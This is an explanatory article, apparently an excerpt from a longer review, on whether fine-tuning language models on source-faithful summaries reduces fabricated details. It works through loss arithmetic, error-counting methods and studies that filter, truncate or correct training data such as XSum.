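# Does fine-tuning on source-faithful data reduce fabrication in summaries?

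## What counts as fabrication in a summary, and what is supervised fine-tuning?

A language model that summarises a document can add details the document does not contain, such as a date, a cause or a diagnosis. One proposed remedy is to train the model further on documents paired with summaries that include only what the documents support. Testing whether this reduces fabrication requires a definition of fabrication and a baseline to compare the trained model against.

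### From predicting text to writing summaries

A large language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pre-training, developers run an enormous amount of writing through the model, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust its numerical weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. What the model can then state from its weights, without being given a document, is its stored knowledge, which researchers call "parametric knowledge".

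A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, so it may not answer a question. In an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a model given "What is the capital of France?" continues with more questions, about Germany and Italy. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it further on prompts paired with good answers so that it learns to imitate those answers token by token. According to Lambert, OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT, an early assistant, used roughly 10,000 such examples, and the openly published Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million. Both recipes followed SFT with preference training, which uses pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

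The same procedure can also train a model for a narrower task. For example, a hospital could fine-tune a finished assistant on its own case notes and the discharge letters its doctors wrote from them. The prompt then contains the source, which is the document or notes the summary should be based on. The answer to imitate is the target summary, which many papers call the reference. A pair is a grounded example if its target contains only what the source supports.

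Training lowers a number called the loss. For a prompt *x* and a target made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, the standard form, as in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026), is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

averaged over all the training examples, where θ stands for the model's weights. Each term takes the probability the model gave to the next target token, with the prompt and the earlier target tokens in view, and turns it into a penalty. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1. A probability of 0.05 costs about 3. The weights then shift a little in whatever direction brings the total down, and the target becomes a more likely thing for the model to write after that prompt.

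Pre-training uses the same loss, but in fine-tuning developers usually mask the prompt, so the model uses the prompt's tokens to make predictions but isn't penalised for failing to predict them. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) describes this arrangement in general terms that cover summarisation. The document is the input, the summary is the expected output, and only the summary's tokens contribute to the loss, so the model is trained to write summaries but not source documents.

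The formula does not measure whether a summary is true or supported by its source. If a target summary contains a date that the source lacks, the loss rewards the model for producing that date just as it would for a supported date. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) argued in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that the summarisation systems of their day were trained to maximise the likelihood of the reference summary, which does not necessarily reward a model for being faithful. Fine-tuning on grounded examples would change the data and leave the loss as it is.

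### Faithful to the source, or true of the world

Faithfulness is the agreement of a summary with its source, whatever is true in the world. Factuality is the agreement of a statement with the world, whatever the source says. Take this invented news item as the source:

> The Eiffel Tower closed to visitors on Tuesday after a lift failed. The operator expects to reopen it on Thursday.

Four one-line summaries, assuming that the item itself is accurate:

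| Summary | Against the source | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower closed on Tuesday after a lift failed. | Supported | True |
| The operator expects to reopen the Eiffel Tower on Friday. | Contradiction | False |
| The Eiffel Tower, completed in 1889, closed on Tuesday. | Fabrication | True |
| The Eiffel Tower, completed in 1925, closed on Tuesday. | Fabrication | False |

A contradiction is content that conflicts with the source. A fabrication is content that the source does not support. The year 1889 is a fabrication even though the tower was completed then, because the news item does not include that year. A model could supply it from stored knowledge. Contradictions can also be true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes a source that dates Google's founding to 2001 and an answer that gives 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the source.

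In 2020, Maynez and colleagues drew these distinctions for summarisation and gave them the names that most papers still use. They counted a summary as hallucinated if the document did not support some part of it, but they did not count paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the document. They called a hallucination "extrinsic" if it added material from outside the document and "intrinsic" if it misused material from the document. One of their examples is an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary dated the election to 2016, which was correct but not in the article. Another system named the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", and a third called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor".

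That last error shows how the terms have shifted slightly. The summary combines the article's own words wrongly, but it does not strictly contradict the article, which never says that Khan had not been mayor. Maynez and colleagues classed the error as intrinsic. Later writers mostly reserve "intrinsic" for outright conflict with the source, and some have changed the meaning of "extrinsic" much more. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, defines an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data, and its "intrinsic" category includes content that the input merely fails to support. An invented detail in a summary that was extrinsic under the 2020 definition can therefore be intrinsic under the 2025 one. The terms "fabrication" and "contradiction" avoid this confusion.

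The differences in vocabulary reflect a disagreement about whether a true addition is an error. Maynez and colleagues accepted additions supported by background knowledge, on the ground that good human summarisers draw on what they know. This is a weak defence of the systems they tested, since over 90 per cent of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. Models' stored knowledge has improved a great deal since then, and the case for tolerance is stronger when the reader wants a technical term explained than when the summary stands in for a record. If a discharge letter mentions a plausible allergy found nowhere in the notes, that is a problem for the next doctor even if the patient has the allergy, because nobody can trace the claim.

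Whether checkers can use knowledge from outside the source can change how human and model summaries compare. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five collections of documents. On one collection, science articles whose prompt invited explanations of specialist terms, the human summaries scored below the model average when only the source counted as evidence, because context the writers had added was marked as fabrication. Their scores recovered when the checkers could consult outside knowledge.

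*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tries to settle such disputes by requiring every study to state the reference world against which it judges claims and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. For a summary, the reference world is the document, which always takes precedence. The scheme is useful, but it could leave fabrications uncounted, and these were the majority of errors in the 2020 study. Under its definition, an output hallucinates only if at least one claim is false, but a claim can also be "unknown". If a summary added a completion date for the tower that the news item neither gives nor denies, the date would be unknown unless the study also stipulated that the item is a complete account.

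Faithfulness and stored knowledge are also separate abilities, as a Google test suite shows. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored the same models on long answers that had to rest on a supplied document and on closed-book questions, which a model must answer from stored knowledge. OpenAI's o3 scored 57 per cent on the closed-book questions and 36 per cent on grounding in a document, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31 per cent and 62 per cent. The two tests differ in difficulty, so comparing one model's scores across them means little, but o3 beat Claude on the closed-book questions and scored lower on grounding. An improvement on one test is not evidence of an improvement on the other.

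### Four ways of counting errors

Human span annotation counts the parts of a summary that readers mark as unsupported by the source. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators review each of 2,500 article-summary pairs, marking unsupported words and labelling them as intrinsic or extrinsic hallucinations. The published count included a summary only if all three annotators had marked at least one of the same words as the same kind of hallucination. This rule is strict, and the same summaries would yield a different rate with two annotators or a majority vote.

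An entailment model is a classifier used to count the summaries, or sentences, that don't follow from the source. Developers train it on pairs of texts labeled "entails", "contradicts" or "neutral". The "contradicts" label corresponds roughly to contradiction of the source, and "neutral" to fabrication, but many studies ignore that difference and keep a single score. Vectara, a company that runs a public leaderboard of hallucination in summaries, has used a classifier that gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and has treated any score below 0.5 as a hallucination. A language model's hallucination rate is then the share of its summaries that score below 0.5.

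Claim splitting counts the statements in a summary that the source does not support. *FActScore* (2023) breaks a text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and checks each against a chosen body of evidence. The score is the number of supported facts divided by the total number of facts. This measures only precision, so a summary with very few facts can score very well.

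A model's measured faithfulness can depend heavily on whether one counts claims, sentences or whole summaries. *Averaging Bias* (2026) split 4,903 summary sentences from one dataset into 23,121 claims, or nearly five per sentence. If one of a sentence's five claims is a fabrication, the sentence is 80 per cent faithful when counted by claims, but it fails under the strict rule that every claim must have support. Now suppose each claim a model writes has a 96 per cent chance of being supported, independently of the others. That model would score 96 per cent by claims, but only about 82 per cent of its five-claim sentences, and about 13 per cent of its summaries of ten such sentences, would be fully supported.

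A language model used as a judge typically counts the responses in which it finds any unsupported claim, though this depends on its instructions. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave three models the document, the request and the response, and asked each whether the whole response was grounded, so a single ungrounded claim meant a fail. They averaged the three judges' scores because models tend to rate their own output more highly. Because a model could otherwise score well with vague answers, they also had the judges disqualify evasive ones, such as saying that a company "faced challenges" when asked why its revenue fell.

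These methods can be combined. A judge can mark spans, as in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025), where GPT-4o labelled the parts of model-written summaries that were inconsistent with their sources. The labels were then used to sort the summaries into good and bad examples for training. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) presents a second Vectara leaderboard to complement the classifier-based one. In it, a language model judges the output with the help of hallucination examples annotated by people. ROUGE, an older measure, belongs to none of the four kinds. It counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, so a fabrication that also appears in the reference raises the score.

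### Compared with what

Liu, Gangal and colleagues ask what a technique that "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has reduced. Answering that for fine-tuning on grounded examples requires a baseline as well as a measure. The two natural baselines are the same model without fine-tuning, given the source and a sensible instruction, and the same model fine-tuned on the original data, before anyone removed or repaired the targets that contain fabrications. Such targets are common in collections that weren't built for the purpose. Maynez and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the journalists' summaries in their news dataset contained something the article did not support.

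Whether fine-tuning on cleaned data appears to reduce fabrication can depend on the baseline. Suppose a model fabricates in 10 per cent of its summaries before fine-tuning, 20 per cent after fine-tuning on uncleaned data, and 12 per cent after fine-tuning on cleaned data. Cleaning the data has cut fabrication by two-fifths, but the model still fabricates slightly more often than it did before fine-tuning. The drop from 20 to 12 matters to someone who must fine-tune anyway, perhaps to get a house style, while the rise from 10 to 12 matters to someone deciding whether to fine-tune at all.

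The question is whether a model writes fewer fabrications after SFT on grounded examples than the same model does without SFT, or after SFT on uncleaned targets. Fabrications are judged against the source alone. Each comparison must use the same unit of counting, and the summaries must match as nearly as possible in how much they say, since a model that has merely learned to write less will also fabricate less.

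## Why would training with the source in view teach a model to use it?

The loss is computed the same way whether or not the source supports a detail, so grounded examples can help only by changing how the model learns to predict the target. The model can lower its loss by looking a detail up if the source contains it, but otherwise it can only guess, and fine-tuning makes those guesses more accurate.

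### One token of a discharge letter

Suppose a target summary contains the sentence "Continue furosemide at 40 mg" (furosemide is a drug that removes excess fluid), and the model has to predict the token "40".

If the notes in the prompt include the dose, the model might initially give "40" a probability of 0.60, a loss of 0.51. Fine-tuning might raise the probability to 0.95, cutting the loss to 0.05. Across many patients, the model lowers the loss by finding the number beside the drug's name and repeating it, because the next patient may take 80 mg and making "40" more likely in every summary would not help.

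Now suppose the notes omit the dose but the targets still include one. Half the patients take 40 mg, half take 20 mg, and nothing else in the notes indicates which. If the model gives "40" the probability *p* and "20" the rest, its average loss is

$$\bar{L}(p) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-p)$$

The average loss is lowest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 0.69. A model that put 0.95 on "40" would have a loss of 0.05 for half the patients and 3.00 for the other half, an average of 1.52. The best the model can do is learn how common each dose is. Since every target includes a dose, the model also learns to write one whatever the notes contain, and for new patients like these it will be wrong about half the time.

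The floor of 0.69 assumes that the model can't memorise individual patients. It can do so over several passes through the data, which lowers the training loss but not the loss on new patients. Memorising new facts can also make a model hallucinate about things it knew before, according to *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026).

The same arithmetic applies to whether the model mentions a dose at all. Suppose that 1,000 sets of notes give no dose, and that the doctors added one from memory in 300 of the letters. After "furosemide", the next token is "at" in those 300 letters and a full stop in the other 700. The loss is lowest when the model gives "at" a probability of 0.3. If it samples words according to these probabilities, about 30 per cent of its summaries of such notes will contain a fabricated dose, the same rate as in the training data.

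With grounded examples, all 1,000 sentences would stop at "furosemide", and the probability of "at" would fall towards zero. But the training set also needs notes that do contain the dose, with targets that repeat it, so that the model has to check the notes to get a low loss on both kinds of example. If every source contained a dose, "always write a dose" would fit the data just as well as "write a dose if the notes have one".

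Fine-tuning can teach a model to add figures that are not in the source. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, and trained a second version on questions and arithmetic as well. They then asked for summaries of texts that contained no absolute figures. The original model stated a sum of money in 0.8 per cent of cases and the fine-tuned versions in 90 to 100 per cent. Some figures, such as "USD 3.3 billion", recurred in summaries of unrelated texts, as one would expect if the model had learned which figures are common in financial reports. Either of the faults described above could have caused this, since the training targets may have contained figures that their inputs lacked, or the inputs may always have contained figures. Li and Liu say the arithmetic examples contained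 no signal of when to leave a number out.

### Imitation reproduces the errors in the data

The 30 per cent in the dose example is an instance of a general property of the loss. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, write the average loss as a sum of two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[\ln p_\theta] = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p_\theta) + H(p_{\text{ref}})$$

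*p*_ref is the distribution of reference summaries for a given source. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from *p*_ref, and is zero when they match. The entropy *H*, which is 0.69 in the dose example, measures how unpredictable the references are given the source, and training can't reduce it. A model with the lowest possible loss therefore writes summaries like the references, including their fabrications.

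Kang and Hashimoto classified 300 headlines from Gigaword, a collection that pairs news text with headlines, and found that 35 per cent contained facts missing from the text. For example, one text was about new Microsoft software, and its headline added "Thursday". A model that gives "Thursday" a high probability there will also add days of the week to other headlines. The headlines with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest, so about a third of the headlines contributed nearly half of the total loss.

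Models can even exceed the error rate of their training data. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) studied chat systems that base their replies on a supplied text. In Wizard of Wikipedia, one of their three datasets, 62 per cent of the human replies contained something the text did not support. After fine-tuning on that dataset, GPT-2 did this in 81 per cent of its replies, and the rate rose by about 15 points on each of the other two. Many of these additions were opinions and personal remarks, which are normal in conversation, so the percentages don't apply to summaries.

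Dziri and colleagues suggest several causes for the increase but did not separate their effects. One is that the systems sampled only from the most likely tokens that together cover 60 per cent of the probability. In the dose example, if 62 per cent of the targets added a dose, this rule would keep only "at", and the model would fabricate a dose every time. If only 30 per cent added one, the rule would keep only the full stop, and the model would never fabricate a dose. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the rate in the training data, but the sampling method can make the rate in the output higher or lower.

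Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) produced the 50:50 guess in an experiment reported in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions without any source. In one training set, the right answer was B for half of the questions unfamiliar to the model and C for the other half. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model's predictions came to an even split between B and C. A second model, trained on answers spread evenly over A to D, moved towards an even spread over all four options. On familiar questions, both models favoured the right answer.

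They also ran a version with trivia questions. When the target was "I don't know" for exactly the unfamiliar questions, the model learned to give that answer more often as questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" targets at random, familiarity didn't affect how often the model gave that answer. Similarly, target summaries should lack details where their sources lack them. Targets that are merely short would teach a model to write less, but not which details to leave out.

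### Supplying the missing knowledge

If this account is right, a fact the model does not know should be harmless in a training answer if the prompt contains it. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) argue that training a model on answers beyond its knowledge teaches it to guess, but when their method lists the claims a model would have to know, it leaves out any that the prompt provides.

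Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Learning or Self-aligning?*. They gave multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law to three base models: LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B. For each model and subject, they kept between about 500 and 2,500 questions that the model got wrong even with five worked examples in the prompt. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these questions with the correct answers. For another copy, they added a passage to each question with the knowledge needed to answer it. Both training sets also included general instructions to keep training stable.

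They then tested the models on three sets of questions. One set was held out from the training datasets. The other two came from MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, with one covering the same subject as the training questions and the other covering different subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four training subjects.

| Model | Training | Same dataset | Same subject | Other subjects |
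|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Without passages | 31.1 | 33.8 | 32.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | With passages | 37.6 | 43.7 | 40.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Without passages | 34.5 | 37.4 | 37.2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | With passages | 41.5 | 49.5 | 46.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Without passages | 38.8 | 35.9 | 39.1 |
| Mistral-7B | With passages | 37.2 | 43.5 | 45.0 |

Overall accuracy was 42.8 per cent after training with passages and 35.6 per cent without them. Training with passages lowered accuracy in only one case, by 1.6 points for Mistral-7B on questions from the training datasets.

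Ren and colleagues tested the models without passages. Their result therefore shows that supplying the knowledge during training prevented some damage to the models, which fits the idea that they had read the answer instead of trying to memorise it. But it doesn't show that they became better readers, and multiple-choice accuracy is a very different measure from the faithfulness of a summary. The passages were also unusually helpful compared with most hospital notes, because GPT-3.5 was given the correct answer and told to write passages that would let a layperson answer the question.

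The comparison has another weakness. In the training formats that Ren and colleagues print, the target includes an explanation after the answer only when there is no passage. The explanations probably contained more unknown facts, and training the models to write explanations at all may have changed them. Some of the 7-point gap could come from this difference.

Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud*, tried much the same idea on open-ended instructions. When a model lacked the knowledge behind a training answer, they added a snippet containing it to the instruction, a method they called open-book tuning. GPT-4 then judged whether the model's answers on four benchmarks conflicted with known facts. For two sizes of Llama 2 and for Mistral 7B, hallucination rates were lower than with ordinary fine-tuning in all twelve comparisons, but only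 by 0.3 to 4.8 percentage points. For Pythia 7B, a weaker model, they were higher on three of the four benchmarks, by as much as 7.6 points. Pythia needed snippets for about 30 per cent of its training examples, and Wan and colleagues suspect that it then struggled with instructions that came without one.

These rates measure factuality. Wan and colleagues also included two tasks that require summarising supplied text, one of them writing clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. They scored these tasks only with ROUGE, which measures word overlap, so neither a rise nor a fall in the score is strong evidence about fabrication. Open-book tuning raised ROUGE-L in four of the eight model-task combinations and lowered it in the other four.

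### Do the models rely more on what they read?

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, tested the step that Ren and colleagues left out, by varying the documents at test time as well as in training. They fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on difficult multiple-choice questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Some copies saw no documents during training, and others saw eight one-sentence documents that supported the right answer. At test time the prompt contained supporting documents, no documents, or misleading ones written to steer the model towards a wrong answer. The percentages of correct answers for the smallest and largest models were:

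| Model | Training | Supporting documents | No documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | None | 60.7 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
| 0.6B | Without documents | 49.7 | 32.3 | 26.9 |
| 0.6B | With documents | 73.8 | 23.2 | 8.9 |
| 14B | None | 85.4 | 63.5 | 36.9 |
| 14B | Without documents | 86.6 | 64.1 | 43.4 |
| 14B | With documents | 89.8 | 58.4 | 28.5 |

Every model trained with documents became better at answering from documents than both the original model and a copy trained without them. The gain over the original was 13 points for the smallest model and about 4 for the largest, which already used documents well. Relevance mattered more than length, since copies trained with eight documents from another subject behaved much like those trained with none.

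Uzunoglu and colleagues treat the fall in the last column as a loss of robustness, which is right for factuality. For a summary, though, the fall is closer to what we want, because a faithful summary repeats the dose in the notes even if that dose is wrong.

Training with passages left Ren and colleagues' models more accurate on questions without documents than training without passages did, but it left the Qwen3 models in this study less accurate. The choice of training questions may explain the difference. Ren and colleagues kept only questions that the model got wrong, so training without passages meant drilling it on facts it didn't know. The Qwen3 models also trained on questions they could already answer, and practising those without documents did them little harm and sometimes helped.

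Uzunoglu and colleagues also looked at where in the network learning happened. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, including those of the documents, while researchers associate feed-forward layers with stored facts. Training with relevant documents shifted the balance of updates towards attention in all 20 combinations of model and subject. In a further test on the three smallest models, they updated only one kind of layer at a time. The attention-only versions were 2 to 9 points more accurate than the feed-forward-only versions with supporting documents, and 6 to 12 points less accurate with misleading ones. This is good evidence that such training changes how much a model relies on its prompt, at least when it has to choose an answer from a list.

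They also give a theoretical reason. To keep the average loss on a task below some limit, the weights must store a minimum amount of information about the task. Adding text to the prompt can't raise that minimum, since a model could ignore the text, and useful text may lower it. The proof establishes that the weights can store less, but not that training will find such a solution.

Whether training with the source in view teaches a model to use it seems to depend on how easy the source is to use. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch on four artificial tasks, with worked examples in the prompt. As the number of examples grew, the models came to depend on them for operations on bits and on strings of letters, but not for digit arithmetic or a simple cipher. Gradients during training shrank only on the first two tasks, which suggests that the examples made it easier to reach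 a low loss on those tasks.

A model can easily learn to copy a dose from beside a drug's name. Working out from ten days of notes why a doctor stopped the drug is harder, and the model might lower its loss sooner by learning the usual reasons. The training prompt can also reduce the pressure to learn a behavior that applies across prompts. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes this for undesirable traits. When the training prompt already calls for the trait, the model may learn to show it only when a similar cue is present. Similarly, a model trained on one format of hospital notes could learn to check the source only when it sees that format.

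Training on answers a model already knows can also make it rely more on memory and less on the prompt, according to earlier work that *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) summarises. This is more of a risk with news about famous people than with a dose in a patient's private records, which the model is unlikely to have seen before.

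## Did removing unfaithful examples help in news summarisation?

Much of the early evidence on cleaning training data comes from XSum, a collection of BBC articles whose target summaries often contain facts that aren't in the articles. Researchers dropped the faulty summaries, skipped them during training or edited them. The resulting models usually fabricated less than models trained on the original data, but how much less depended heavily on the method and on how the researchers counted errors.

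### How XSum came to contain fabrications

In *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) wanted a dataset on which a model could not do well by copying sentences. BBC articles often open with a sentence in which a journalist says what the story is about. Narayan and colleagues collected 226,711 archived articles from 2010 to 2017, using each opening sentence as the target summary and the rest as the source. The average source has 431 words and the average target 23.

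This did make copying harder. About 36 per cent of the words in the targets do not appear in their sources, compared with 17 per cent in similar collections from CNN and the Daily Mail. Some of these words paraphrase the source, but others add facts. Journalists can expect people to read the opening sentence first, so the later paragraphs need not repeat what it says. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a source that begins "Archibald, 22, dominated the event". Its target supplies the cyclist's first name, the competition and the city, none of which is in the source. The journalist did not invent these details, which became fabrications only when the dataset's designers separated the opening sentence from the rest of the article.

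Maynez and colleagues annotated summaries of 500 articles from the XSum news dataset. They found unsupported content in 76.9 per cent of the journalists' sentences and, depending on the model, in 73.1 to 79.3 per cent of the summaries by four models trained on XSum.

The totals are similar, as one would expect from models that imitate their targets, but the errors differ. The journalists' additions were presumably true, while nearly all of the models' were false. The models also misused material from the article in 17 to 20 per cent of their summaries, compared with 7 per cent for the journalists. Cleaning the targets could stop a model from learning to add facts, but it seems less likely to stop the model from misusing the article, since most of that misuse can't have come from imitating the targets.

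### Dropping examples with missing names

Medical experts can clean a small set of hospital summaries by hand, but XSum has about 204,000 training pairs, so researchers needed an automatic rule. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, used named entities, such as people, places and organisations. Their program deleted any target sentence containing a name that did not appear in the source. An XSum target has only one sentence, so deleting it removed the whole example, and the training set shrank by a third, to about 135,000 pairs.

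They then fine-tuned BART, a summarisation model of the time, separately on the original and filtered data. After training on the original data, 6.4 per cent of the names in the model's summaries were missing from the source, compared with 1.8 per cent after training on the filtered data. Word overlap (ROUGE-L) fell only from 37.2 to 36.9. These are averages over five training runs, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

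The improvement is in one kind of error, though. The program did not check dates, times or numbers, and it accepted a name if any part of it matched, so "Nigel Goldsmith" would pass in an article about Zac Goldsmith. Nan and colleagues also tested only on articles whose targets passed the filter, which excludes articles where the journalist had added a name. One of their examples suggests that the filtered model sometimes avoided wrong names by using fewer names. Given an article about a coffee study in Italy and the Netherlands, the original model compared those countries with the UK, which the article never mentions. The filtered model wrote that the desire to drink coffee may be in our DNA, and named no country.

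### Skipping examples with a high loss

Loss truncation, which Kang and Hashimoto proposed in 2020, skips the training examples with the highest losses, so it needs no tool for finding names. They found that Gigaword headlines with new facts had a higher average loss than the others, and that more than 80 per cent of the headlines with a loss above 40 contained new facts. Skipping such examples should therefore remove many fabrications.

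The model first trains on all the data, because losses early in training are a poor guide to which examples are bad. The program then sets a cutoff from the last 10,000 losses and skips updates for examples whose loss is above it. On Gigaword, Kang and Hashimoto set the cutoff to skip 60 per cent of the examples.

Crowd workers then rated how much of the information in each headline was in the article. The new method averaged 3.79, ordinary training with beam search (a standard way of finding a high-probability output) averaged 3.51, and the original headlines averaged 3.63. A model can beat the original headlines here because about a third of them contain facts that are not in the article. But the new method combined truncation with a second step, in which the program generated many headlines and picked from the tenth to which the model gave the highest probability, so we cannot tell from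 these ratings how much each step helped. The combination also produced much less varied headlines than ordinary sampling, though variety matters less in a summary than in a story.

Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tried loss truncation on XSum and four other datasets. They counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained a name, date or number (or, in the medical datasets, a medical condition) that was not in the source. They also tested a version that set the cutoff using only the loss on these entities, a filter that removed the sentence with the missing entity, and a filter that removed the whole example. The table shows the percentage of hallucinated summaries on three of the datasets. Cochrane pairs abstracts of medical reviews with summaries written by experts.

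| Training | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail | Cochrane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 76.9 | 68.1 | 69.3 |
| Loss truncation | 72.6 | 58.8 | 42.7 |
| Loss truncation, entities only | 75.5 | 61.3 | 20.6 |
| Sentences removed | 70.0 | 32.0 | 42.1 |
| Examples removed | 69.3 | 66.7 | 37.1 |

Every method reduced the rate on these three datasets, but none got XSum below 69 per cent. The method with the best result on Cochrane also cut ROUGE-L by more than half, from 44.7 to 21.8. Removing whole examples from Cochrane left only 245 of 3,568.

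Part of the contrast with Nan and colleagues comes from how the two papers count. On CNN/Daily Mail, Nan and colleagues found that only 0.6 per cent of the names in their unfiltered model's summaries were missing from the source. At about five names per summary, roughly 3 per cent of summaries would contain such a name. Flores and Cohan's figure for the same dataset is 68 per cent. The models were similar, so most of the gap must come from the counting rules, which differ in whether they check dates and numbers and in how they match names.

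Flores and Cohan started with a BART model already fine-tuned on XSum and trained it for one more pass through the cleaned data. Their XSum results therefore show how well cleaned data stops a model from fabricating after it has learned to, which is probably harder than not teaching it to fabricate in the first place.

### When a fabrication has a low loss

Loss truncation had another problem on XSum, where no cutoff could separate targets with a missing entity from the others. After one pass through the data, the average loss was 0.049 for targets with a missing entity and 0.043 for the others, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Most words in a target are not entities, and their losses obscure the difference.

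Measuring loss only on the entities solved this on Cochrane, where entities missing from the source had an average loss of 1.59 and supported ones 0.33. Many Cochrane targets state that the evidence is current to a certain date, and a model quickly learns that phrase but can't predict the date, which the source does not give. On XSum, missing entities had a lower average loss than supported ones (0.95 against 1.35), so a cutoff based on entity loss would tend to remove the wrong examples.

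In the furosemide example, suppose that 77 per cent of the letters add a dose that the notes lack, half of them 40 mg and half 20 mg. For these letters, a model that has learned these rates has a loss of −ln 0.77 = 0.26 for starting to write a dose and another 0.69 for predicting which one, a total of 0.95. The loss is higher for a letter that correctly stops after the drug's name, at −ln 0.23 = 1.47, so loss truncation would discard the faithful letters first. The method assumes that fabrications have a high loss, which is reasonable if they are rare, but about three-quarters of XSum's targets contain one.

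Some of XSum's additions are also easy to predict. One target that Flores and Cohan print adds "Belfast" to a story about a fire at the Holiday Inn in Hope Street, and a model might have learned where that hotel is. A supported name can be harder to predict if the article mentions several people the journalist could have chosen.

### Correcting the targets instead

Removing an unfaithful example also discards any accurate content in it. Wan and Bansal (2022), in *FACTPEGASUS*, edited the target summaries instead. When a target contained a name that was not in the source, their program first looked for a similar name there. For example, it changed "Mikel Arteta" to "Arteta" where the article used only the surname. If it found no similar name, it deleted the original name and the words that depended on it grammatically. The article on Arteta's new coaching job did not mention Manchester City,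 so the program removed the club from the target.

Wan and Bansal tested the corrections on a model whose pre-training they had designed to favour well-supported sentences. They used an entailment model to check its XSum summaries. The table gives the percentages of sentences and tokens with errors, and the ROUGE-L scores.

| Training on XSum | Sentence errors | Token errors | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
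| None | 38.9 | 7.7 | 24.2 |
| Original targets | 59.3 | 12.3 | 33.0 |
| Missing names replaced where possible | 55.1 | 10.6 | 32.5 |
| Missing names replaced or deleted | 39.0 | 6.1 | 31.2 |

Compared with the original targets, the full correction cut sentence errors by a third and halved token errors, but lowered ROUGE-L by about two points. Replacing names did little by itself, so most of the benefit came from deleting them.

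Compared with no fine-tuning, fine-tuning on the original targets raised sentence errors by 20 points. Fine-tuning on the corrected targets left sentence errors unchanged and lowered token errors. The model mainly gained the BBC's style and choice of content, which shows up in the higher ROUGE-L, without the usual increase in errors. In a separate test, a similar model trained without the corrections had begun to make more errors after only ten examples.

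The model without fine-tuning in this comparison was pre-trained to restore a sentence missing from a document. It was not a modern assistant instructed to stick to the source, and its summaries were probably less useful than those of the fine-tuned models.

Crowd workers also judged summaries of 100 articles. They rated 39.7 per cent of the summaries from the complete FactPEGASUS system as factual, compared with 24.7 per cent for BART and 27.3 per cent for a model with the older pre-training method and none of the changes. A version of BART whose loss left out words that an entailment model had marked as unsupported scored 32.0 per cent. The workers' ratings of how informative the summaries were did not differ significantly. The complete system adds two further training techniques to the corrections, but these barely changed the automatic scores. Correction therefore helped by a human measure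 as well, although about six in ten of the complete system's summaries were still not rated factual.

### Cleaner data, or just less of it?

Filters can remove a lot of data. *XL-Sum*, a later BBC collection in more than 40 languages, has the same fault as XSum. In *mFACE* (2022), an entailment model classified 28 per cent of the Punjabi target summaries and 69 per cent of the Japanese ones as supported. In all but three languages, the figure was below half. Filtering left 557 of the 1,313 training examples in Scottish Gaelic, which is very few for learning to summarise in a language.

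Guo and colleagues scored every article-summary pair in XSum with three automatic checkers and dropped any pair that fell in the lowest quarter on any of them, which left 58 per cent. They then fine-tuned one copy of BART on the filtered set, one on the full set and one on a random 58 per cent. The random subset was a control to show whether any changes came from cleaner data or just from less data.

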